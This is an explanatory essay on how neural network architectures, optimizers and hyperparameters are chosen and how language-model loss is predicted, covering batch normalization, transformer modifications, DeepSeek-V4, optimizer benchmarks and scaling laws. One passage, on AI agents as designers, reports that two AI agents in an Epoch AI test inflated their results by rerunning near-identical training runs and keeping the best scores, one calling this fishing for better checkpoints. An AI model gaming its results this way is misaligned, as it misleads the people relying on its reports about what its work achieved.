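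In Shazeer's experiment, the gap between ReLU and SwiGLU shrank from 0.053 to 0.041 when training was eight times as long. This result is compatible with two explanations. Gates might only speed up training, in which case an ungated network should eventually catch up, or they might make better use of each parameter, in which case some of the gap should remain.

### Batch normalization

Shazeer left his result unexplained, but an explanation published alongside a successful component can also be wrong. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that rescales each unit's weighted sum z using the other examples in the same training batch:

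output = γ × (z − m)/√(v + ε) + β

Here m and v are the mean and variance of z over the batch, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training adjusts γ and β. If a unit's sums for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the layer first turns them into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. After training, the layer uses fixed averages instead of the batch's mean and variance, so the output for one image no longer depends on the others.

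Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalization layers to a leading image-recognition network, which then reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. They attributed the speedup to reduced "internal covariate shift". Every training step changes the early layers, which changes the inputs to the later layers, so the later layers must keep adjusting. Normalization was supposed to keep those inputs stable.

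Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation by adding random noise after each normalization layer in an image-recognition network and changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the layer inputs less stable than in a network with no normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without it. Adding the same noise to the network without normalization stopped it from training.

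They also measured the shift more directly, by calculating how much updating the earlier layers changed a layer's gradient. Batch normalization often made this change larger. The effect was clearest in a 25-layer linear network, which had almost no shift without normalization. With normalization, the gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

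Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that a gradient remains accurate over a longer step and designers can use higher learning rates. Early in training, normalization reduced the change in the gradient along each step by a factor of nearly 100. Other ways of rescaling the sums gave similar benefits even though they made the layer inputs less stable. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers another explanation, in which the layer helps by letting training adjust the length of a unit's list of weights separately from its direction.

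The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that the original explanation of normalization, that it reduces internal covariate shift, does not seem to be valid. The main text of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still gives that explanation. A student who learns it can still use the layer successfully, because the evidence that the layer works comes from many training runs, not from the explanation. The mistake matters more to someone designing a replacement, who might reject the other rescaling methods because they make the inputs less stable.

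### Which improvements survive a second test

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, usually with experiments showing an improvement. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 of these changes in one codebase. Starting from a model with 223 million parameters, they kept either the parameter count or the computation about the same where they could. They used the same hyperparameters throughout, except for a different optimizer in a few variants. They pretrained every version on the same text and tested it on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

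| Version | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| RMS normalization (a simpler normalization layer) | 1.821 | 75.45 |
| Switch Transformer (a mixture of experts with 1.1 billion parameters) | 1.758 | 75.38 |
| Transparent attention (extra connections between layers) | 1.874 | 54.31 |
| Universal Transformer (one block of layers applied repeatedly) | 2.053 | 70.13 |

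Most of the changes didn't help. Most of those that did were minor (such as SwiGLU), made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. To check their reimplementations for programming mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 methods. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

The fixed hyperparameters are a more serious concern, since they may have suited the standard transformer best. Narang and colleagues replied that a useful change should not need special tuning, and that a few of the other architectures should have done well by luck. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and the best loss, 2.265, was still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182 after the same number of steps. They concluded that improvements often depend on details of the original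 code and task.

Architecture rankings can also depend on model size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) trained more than 100 models, using ten architectures and sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best architecture at one size was often not the best at another. The standard transformer improved fastest as computation increased, although it wasn't the best at every size. The other nine architectures included a gated transformer, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that gates make a language model's loss fall faster with size. However, Tay and colleagues trained all the models for the same number of steps, and they warned that they had scaled up the largest Switch Transformer poorly.

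### Tests on larger models in 2026

Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the 2021 experiment in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), using 19 newer changes and a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on 12 sets of questions and trained the baseline three times to see how much its score varied by chance. The baseline averaged 48.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six changes seemed to improve on it, six lowered accuracy, and seven were too close to the baseline to tell.

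With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained significant. Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, raised the average by 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization layers, raised it by 0.7 points, but diverged in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Even the evidence for Softpick is not very strong, because the correction requires a p-value below about 0.0026 and comparing three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gives 0.0053.

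The choice of measurement also mattered. Replacing the usual attention weights with separate sigmoids raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered average accuracy by 16 points, so a team that looked only at the loss would have missed most of the decline in performance.

A short test can also hide a real improvement. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied Canon layers, which add to each token's numbers a learned weighted sum of the numbers for that token and the three before it. They increase a transformer's parameter count by at most 0.15 percent. Random variation had hidden their benefit in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu then trained the models for at least ten times as long and tuned the learning rate for each version.

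| Parameters, training tokens | MMLU without Canon layers | MMLU with Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 53.2% | 56.1% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 60.6% | 62.4% |

On a broader average of 13 tests, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them at every size. The models with Canon layers also encoded token positions differently, so the gain may not come entirely from the added layers. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, and few teams can afford to test every idea at that price. Allen-Zhu first found the benefit using artificial tasks in models of under 100 million parameters, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run.

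This weakens the negative conclusion that Zhao and colleagues reached. Their 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on only 23 billion tokens, so some of the changes they rejected might have helped in a longer run. Small tests don't always mislead, though. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) used small runs to recover the known advantage of normalizing before each layer instead of after it, on the assumption that both versions would eventually reach the same loss.

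The standard transformer remains in use even though other designs do better on some tasks. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced its activation functions and attention formula with adjustable curves and fitted them to particular tasks. The new versions learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as the standard transformer, but many did worse than it on other artificial tasks. The gains on ordinary text and code carried over better, but they were small, and the curves took more computation than the standard components. A developer of a general-purpose language model therefore has little reason to adopt them.

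### DeepSeek-V4

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed recipe for a large language model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The developers kept the transformer, the general design of the experts, and the practice of training the model to predict an additional token from its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. They changed the attention layers, the connections between layers and the optimizer. The two versions have these main settings:

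| Setting | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Layers | 43 | 61 |
| Width | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Experts per layer, besides one that every token uses | 256 | 384 |
| Of these, experts chosen per token | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden units per expert | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 128 |
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
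| Largest batch, in tokens | 75.5 million | 94.4 million |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00027 | 0.0002 |

Both models use the Muon optimizer for most weights, with a momentum of 0.95 and a weight decay of 0.1, and AdamW for the rest. The learning rate rises for 2,000 steps, stays at its peak for most of training, and then falls to a tenth of the peak. Training begins with passages of about 4,000 tokens and lengthens them in stages to a million. To keep the computation for such long texts manageable, some attention layers compress every 4 tokens into one entry and attend only to the most relevant entries. Others compress every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries.

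Theory did help with the connections between layers. The developers wanted to use hyper-connections, which replace a residual network's single running total with several (four in V4) and mix them at every layer. They found that training deep networks this way was often unstable. Zhao and colleagues had similar trouble. Hyper-connections lowered accuracy by 2 points in their smaller model and made training diverge in the larger one.

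If mixing enlarged the totals by 10 percent per layer, they would grow more than 300-fold over 61 layers. DeepSeek's developers therefore required the mixing weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1 in every row and column. Each new total is then a weighted average of the old ones before the layer adds its own output, so the mixing cannot enlarge them. The developers enforced this approximately by alternately rescaling the rows and columns, and chose 20 rounds as "a practical value".

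The developers had no comparable argument for the worst problem in training. The loss repeatedly jumped, and going back to an earlier saved version of the model helped only until the next jump. They noticed that the jumps always came with extremely large values in the expert layers, and that routing tokens to experts seemed to make these values even larger. They found two remedies.

One remedy is to process the text with the model's current weights but choose the experts using weights from some steps earlier. A sudden change in the weights then cannot immediately change which experts receive which tokens. The computer fetches each batch early, calculates the router's choices and stores them until the batch's turn comes. Training is about 20 percent slower while this method is on, so the developers had it switch on automatically only after a jump, following a short return to an earlier state,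 and later switched it off again. The extra time was negligible over the whole run.

The other remedy limits the values inside SwiGLU, which multiplies an ungated sum by a gate. Queiruga credits this multiplication for SwiGLU's accuracy, but it can also produce extreme values. For example, two values of 100 give 10,000. The developers clamped the ungated sum to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, so no hidden unit's output can exceed 100 in size. The gate needs no lower limit because Swish never falls below about −0.28.

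The developers report that both remedies kept training stable without making the model worse. They write that a full theoretical understanding of why these work "remains an open question", and that they published the remedies so other researchers could investigate.

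## How settings are tuned and methods compared

Design rules determine some of a network's settings, and a team finds the rest by training the network repeatedly with different values. This search affects whether a comparison between two architectures or optimizers is fair, because a better method with badly chosen settings can lose to a worse one with good settings.

### Grid search and random search

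In a grid search, the designer picks a few values for each setting and tries every combination. In a random search, the computer draws a new value for every setting in each trial. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that random search usually finds good settings sooner than grid search.

Suppose a designer has time for nine training runs, and the learning rate matters but the weight decay makes almost no difference. A grid of three learning rates and three weight decays tests only three learning rates, each three times, while nine random trials test nine different ones. If the good learning rates fill a tenth of the range, an evenly spaced grid includes one about a third of the time, and the random trials include one 61 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁹).

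Grid search wastes more trials as the number of settings grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials and six settings, where a grid can test only about two values of each setting, while random search tests 60 values of each.

If good configurations fill a share p of the search space, the chance that T random trials include at least one of them is

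1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

The number of settings affects this chance only through p. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a formula for the case where good values fill half the range of every setting that matters. With three such settings, an eighth of all configurations are good, and 23 trials give a 95 percent chance of finding one. With ten, the same chance takes 3,067 trials. Adding settings that make no difference doesn't change either number of trials.

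Bergstra and Bengio tested random search on eight image tasks, such as recognising rotated digits and telling tall rectangles from wide ones. In each trial, they chose random values for seven settings of a network with one hidden layer. Eight random trials did at least as well as earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials. When they also varied how they prepared the images, random search took 32 trials to beat the grid consistently, but with 64 or more it found better networks than when preparation was fixed.

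A statistical analysis of the trials showed why so few were enough. Only one to four of the seven settings had much effect on any one task. The learning rate always mattered, but which others did depended on the task. For example, the number of hidden units mattered for the rectangles, and the penalty on large weights mattered for the rotated digits. A designer who knew which settings mattered could build a good grid for one task, but would need a different grid for the next.

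Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older type of network with 32 settings in these experiments. It matched an expert's combination of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets and beat it on one. Bergstra and other colleagues had already called random search unreliable for these networks in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011). They got better results from methods that choose each trial based on earlier ones.

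Those methods choose the configuration with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. Suppose the best loss so far is 2.00. One candidate will almost certainly reach 1.98, so its expected improvement is about 0.02. Another is equally likely to reach 1.90 or 2.20. Its average loss is higher, but its expected improvement is 0.05, because a result of 2.20 wastes only the time the trial took and so counts as zero improvement. The method therefore tries the riskier candidate.

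### Small models are harder to tune

Many researchers have found that results from small models are unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and two other researchers, attributes this mostly to poor tuning. The team trained transformers with about 4 million to 268 million parameters, choosing random values in each run for seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and length of warmup. They ran more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest.

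They then tried to fit a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to model size and the amount of data. They fitted it to the best runs of models with up to 34 million parameters and checked it on the larger models. With only 4 configurations per size, they saw no such law.

Good configurations were rare in the smallest models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one such configuration therefore requires 37 trials at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. The last two columns of the table give the chance, calculated from these percentages, that no trial finds one.

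| Configurations per size | Fitted scaling law | All miss at 4 million parameters | All miss at 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not visible | 72% | 27% |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate | 27% | 0.5% |
| 64 | visible but imprecise | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 256 | accurate | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 64 configurations, a search at either size almost always gets within 0.1 bits of the best loss, but fitting an accurate scaling law seems to require runs even closer to the best loss. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, though researchers have argued over which parameters to count. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the squared error of the predictions by 98 percent, but a recognizable law had appeared without it.

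Larger models also had fewer settings that mattered. Around the best configuration, the loss forms a smooth bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, is roughly the number of steep directions. Ignoring random variation between runs, the gap between the best of T random trials and the true optimum is proportional to T^(−2/γ). Running four times as many trials therefore halves the gap if γ is 4 and divides it by 16 if γ is 1. In these experiments, γ fell towards 1 as the models grew, while the amount of training data had much less effect on it.

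This would help explain why the maximal update parametrization and fitted formulas both give workable settings for large models, since small errors in the settings do little harm at that size. But the percentages depend on the search ranges, which for the learning rate ran from 0.00001 to 0.1. The researchers also warn that the effective number might change differently under another parametrization. Their largest model was thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

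Small models can be tuned thoroughly because each training run takes relatively little computation. If the training data grow in proportion to the model, the computation grows with the square of the model's size. One run with a billion parameters then takes as much computation as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

### Where to put the normalization layers

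The team tested their method on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The original transformer of 2017 normalizes the running total after each layer has added its output:

new total = Norm(total + layer(total))

This is post-norm. It made training delicate, so in 2018 Baevski and Auli moved the normalization to the layer's input, an arrangement called pre-norm:

new total = total + layer(Norm(total))

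A year later, in an influential comparison, pre-norm worked better in most settings, but post-norm worked better for translation between languages with plenty of training data. The matter was settled only in 2020, when Xiong and colleagues showed theoretically that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training. Its advantage is greatest in deep networks, where experiments are expensive.

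*Small-Scale Experiments* tested pre-norm and post-norm in models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. For pre-norm, the researchers tried 128 configurations at each size. For post-norm, they tried 128 at the largest size and about four times as many at each of the two smaller sizes. The whole experiment used about as much computation as five runs of a billion-parameter model.

Post-norm models were harder to tune than pre-norm models throughout. Their random search scores followed the pattern expected of a well-tuned model only much closer to the optimum. As the models grew, more pre-norm configurations reached a loss near the best one, while post-norm improved only slightly and many of its runs still ended at a worse loss. Within the range tested, pre-norm also reached lower losses for the same computation as the models grew.

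Beyond that range, the answer depended on what the researchers assumed about the scaling law's floor, the loss that would remain however large the model became. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm when they fitted a separate floor for each architecture, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they required both to have the same floor. The two fits predicted the results at 134 million parameters about equally well.

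A small error in the estimated floor can reverse a prediction about which design will do better with much more computation. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor halves with every tenfold increase in computation. Design A has a floor of 2.0 and a current loss of 3.0, and design B has a floor of 1.9 and a current loss of 3.1. After a tenfold increase both reach 2.5, and after a hundredfold increase B has the lower loss, at 2.20 compared with 2.25 for A. If B's floor is really 2.0, A has the lower loss at every size. When the researchers repeated their fits with different samples of 128 runs per size, the estimated floors varied widely.

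The researchers chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune, did better near the measured data, and would stay ahead if the floors were equal. These are sensible reasons, and post-norm had received more tuning at the two smaller sizes, so the comparison wasn't biased against it at those sizes. But the researchers already knew the accepted answer. Someone with the same curves in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that pre-norm was the better choice for the models of the day and that post-norm might do better later.

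### Optimizers and weak baselines

Uneven tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, although many papers have claimed that alternatives train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the gain came from weak settings for AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe, which dates back to GPT-3, made a model with 100 million parameters train twice as fast.

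Several earlier papers had used this recipe as their baseline. If AdamW needs 2 billion tokens to reach a certain loss with the copied learning rate and 1 billion with a better one, a new optimizer that needs 1 billion looks twice as fast but is no faster than AdamW with the better rate. Giving both optimizers identical settings can also skew the comparison. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

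Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to 520 million parameters, they adjusted one setting at a time, cycling through the settings until no change helped. They measured speed by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the largest speedup was only about 1.1 times.

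The fastest methods, such as Muon and Soap, multiply the gradient of a whole weight matrix by other matrices, whereas AdamW rescales the gradient of each weight separately. Even in a good implementation, this extra work can make each step take up to 10 percent longer. A method that reduces the tokens needed by a factor of 1.1 could therefore save almost no time.

The ranking also depended on when the researchers measured it. The loss curves of two optimizers could cross more than once while the learning rate was falling, so someone who stopped early could pick the wrong winner. Muon was best with less data, but Soap and another matrix method, Kron, overtook it when the models trained on at least 160 tokens per parameter.

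Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) also compared 11 optimizers in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of processor time, and likewise found that the ranking changed with batch size and training length. For example, many methods beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW caught up with some of them in longer ones. AdamW also has a setting that controls how slowly it updates its estimate of gradient size. In their long runs, the common value of 0.95 did worse than 0.999.

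The two groups disagree about which optimizers are best.

| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (without experts) | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 124 million to 720 million |
| Tokens per batch | at least 400,000 | 16,000 to 2 million |
| Best optimizers | Muon, Soap and Kron | AdEMAMix and MARS |
| Learning rates in larger models | mostly 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

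Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Small batches give noisy gradients, and MARS and AdEMAMix average out some of the noise, so these methods help more when batches are small. The groups probably chose different batch sizes because their hardware differed. Wen and colleagues used 128 chips, which only large batches could use fully, while the other group seems to have used mostly one to eight.

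This doesn't explain why AdEMAMix and MARS still won on the 720-million-parameter models, which Semenov and colleagues trained with batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute those results to tuning. They say Semenov and colleagues used lower learning rates, partly carried over from smaller models, and did not tune Muon's learning rate separately for the embedding layer. That is plausible, but it is their account of an experiment run by a group they disagree with. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their results cannot show that Muon is better than AdEMAMix.

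Their figure of 1.1 also has a weakness, because they extrapolated the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models instead of searching for them at that size. Neither benchmark shows what happens in models as large as DeepSeek-V4, whose developers chose Muon for most of the weights. The advantage might disappear or level off at a few percent, which would still be worth having in a very expensive run.

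Ranganath's (2026) survey of optimizers, *Navigating LLM Valley*, adds that speed isn't the only reason to switch. AdamW keeps two extra numbers for every parameter, which take up about 8 gigabytes per billion parameters at the usual precision. An optimizer that matches AdamW's loss with less memory could be an improvement even if it isn't faster.

### Searching for architectures automatically

In neural architecture search, a program proposes layouts for a network, trains and scores them, and uses the scores to propose better ones. In 2019, Li and Talwalkar compared this with picking layouts at random from the same set of options, and found that random search was a strong baseline. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* suggests this is because researchers had narrowed the options to layouts that mostly work, after years of experiments on a few standard datasets.

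The number of random trials a search needs depends on the share of good layouts among its options. For a 95 percent chance of finding a good layout, it needs 29 trials if a tenth of the layouts are good, but 2,995 if only one in a thousand is. The people who chose the options may therefore have done more of the designing than the search program, and they did it by the usual trial and copying. A search also cannot find a component missing from its options, so a program that varied only the number and size of ordinary layers would never have found attention.

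### AI agents as designers

An AI agent built on a language model can edit the training program, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of options. In his autoresearch project, Andrej Karpathy had agents try to improve a training program's score. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the changes that worked included adjusting AdamW's constants, multiplying the normalized attention scores by an extra number, and even changing the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices. Karpathy called the adjustments real but not groundbreaking. An improvement from changing the seed is luck, so there is no reason to expect the same seed to help another model.

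Agents are most useful when success is easy to measure. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

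OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent seven months earlier. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those involving launching them. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

Inventing a method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The agents had to invent a post-training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Humans had invented SDPO recently, and neither model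 had seen it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain in runs of similar duration. A more generous reading puts the figure at 35 percent, but it ignores that the method slowed training. Sol also seems to have got its gain by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Keeping the best score can raise the reported result without improving the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of transformer modifications, for example, repeated baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the best of ten would score about 0.3 points above the average. Human researchers get a similar false gain when they tune their own method more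 than the baseline, intentionally or not.

Even the agents that knew about SDPO failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorized the paper, got the highest score by partly reimplementing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them. But this test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye say the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

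*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar weakness in agents given two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. The agents lacked judgment about what to investigate and what the results meant, and an automatic score cannot easily measure that judgment.

Faster trials can still speed up the field. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The figures don't conflict with Epoch AI's result, because a laboratory can improve its models quickly by testing many small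 changes, even if no agent invents a new method alone.

### Rules or faster trial

A search finds settings for one system. To get a design rule, researchers have to find a pattern across many searches and check that it holds for systems outside those searches. Zhou and colleagues did this for the learning rate by fitting a formula to small models and testing it on larger ones.

*Small-Scale Experiments* tried to model how the loss depends on all the settings together as networks grow. The researchers tested many formulas, but none worked consistently, and it was hard to beat the simple assumption that the effect of the settings doesn't change with size. They recommend searching for settings separately at each small size, then using simple rules to extend the results to large models.

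Automated search has mostly made trial and error faster, but it has also produced some general facts about tuning. For example, only a few settings matter at once, and larger models are easier to tune. AI agents could run the thousands of small experiments needed to find more precise patterns. They would have to report failed runs too, because a formula fitted only to lucky results would mislead later designers.

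## Predicting a model's loss and abilities

Developers can't calculate the best design for a language model, but they can often forecast the loss a chosen design will reach. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they want to build. It is harder to forecast what the finished model will be able to do, because many abilities improve irregularly even when the loss falls smoothly.

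### A formula for the loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that a language model's loss follows power laws in the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation used for training. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in model size reduces the loss by the same proportion.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined size and data in one formula:

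L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss, L, is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited text. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

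Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

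A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent, since e^(−1.94) ≈ 0.14. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much computation, but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Its extra loss from limited size is lower, at 0.052, but its extra loss from limited data is 0.251, which brings the total to 1.99. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points higher.

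The formula also gives the best way to divide a budget between size and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a model with 1 percent more parameters can train on about 1 percent less text. This lowers the size term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent. At the best division the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

It follows that the best number of parameters for an amount of computation C grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is ½, so model size and training data should grow at the same rate.

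### Why two teams gave different advice

Kaplan and colleagues had put the exponent a at 0.73. With ten times the computation, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5, so the model and the text should each grow about 3.2 times. With a thousand times the computation, the model should be about 155 times larger if the exponent is 0.73, but only 32 times larger if it is 0.5. The earlier rule influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

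Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run, so in short runs the learning rate hardly fell. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first imitated Kaplan's method, then corrected it one step at a time.

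| Method | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
| Also count the computation in the output layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.497 |

Lowering the learning rate during training mattered little, since the exponent reached 0.5 without it. The other three corrections mattered more, and all affect small models most. Leaving out the output layer underestimates the computation by about 10 percent in the larger models and by about 90 percent in the smallest. The old warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than the best total training length for some small models. Those models needed extra text to get through the warmup, so as computation increased, the best amount of text seemed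 to grow slowly and the best model size seemed to grow fast.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the difference to how the teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team had not counted the embedding layer, which makes up a large share of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a large one's. Pearce and Song used a loss formula fitted to the Chinchilla data to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used. Without counting the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

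The two explanations overlap, but they give different weight to counting. This is partly because Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team had reported before correcting for batch size, while Pearce and Song set out to reproduce the corrected exponent of 0.73.

A developer could not have detected the problem from the quality of the fit. In the imitation of Kaplan's method, the fitted line accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in the best model size, yet its slope was far from 0.5. Each hidden choice distorted the results smoothly, so the points still lay on a line. A developer who extended that line would have built a model much too large for its training data.

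### Mistakes in the Chinchilla constants

Hoffmann and colleagues also made mistakes in their fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to these results and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla's size and data, these constants give a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94.

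Part of the difference came from rounding. The original team had found a β of 0.2849 but printed 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large for 100 billion tokens. The other cause was in their fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. The averages were so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. The early stop also explains why the team reported that the exponent a lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs.

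The corrected constants change the predicted loss by only 0.03, but they lower the best ratio for a model of Chinchilla's size from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20. At the best division of a budget, the size and data sides of the condition are equal. For Chinchilla, the original constants give 0.028 on the size side and 0.046 on the data side, which implies that more text would have helped. The corrected constants give about 0.028 on both sides. Chinchilla still had the right ratio because Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated it in two ways that did not rely on this fit.

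The effect of small errors in the exponents also grows with scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives a formula in which the best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)), where C is the amount of computation. If α is 0.34 and β is 0.28, the ratio of tokens to parameters roughly doubles when computation grows a thousandfold, but with the corrected exponents it falls by about 16 percent.

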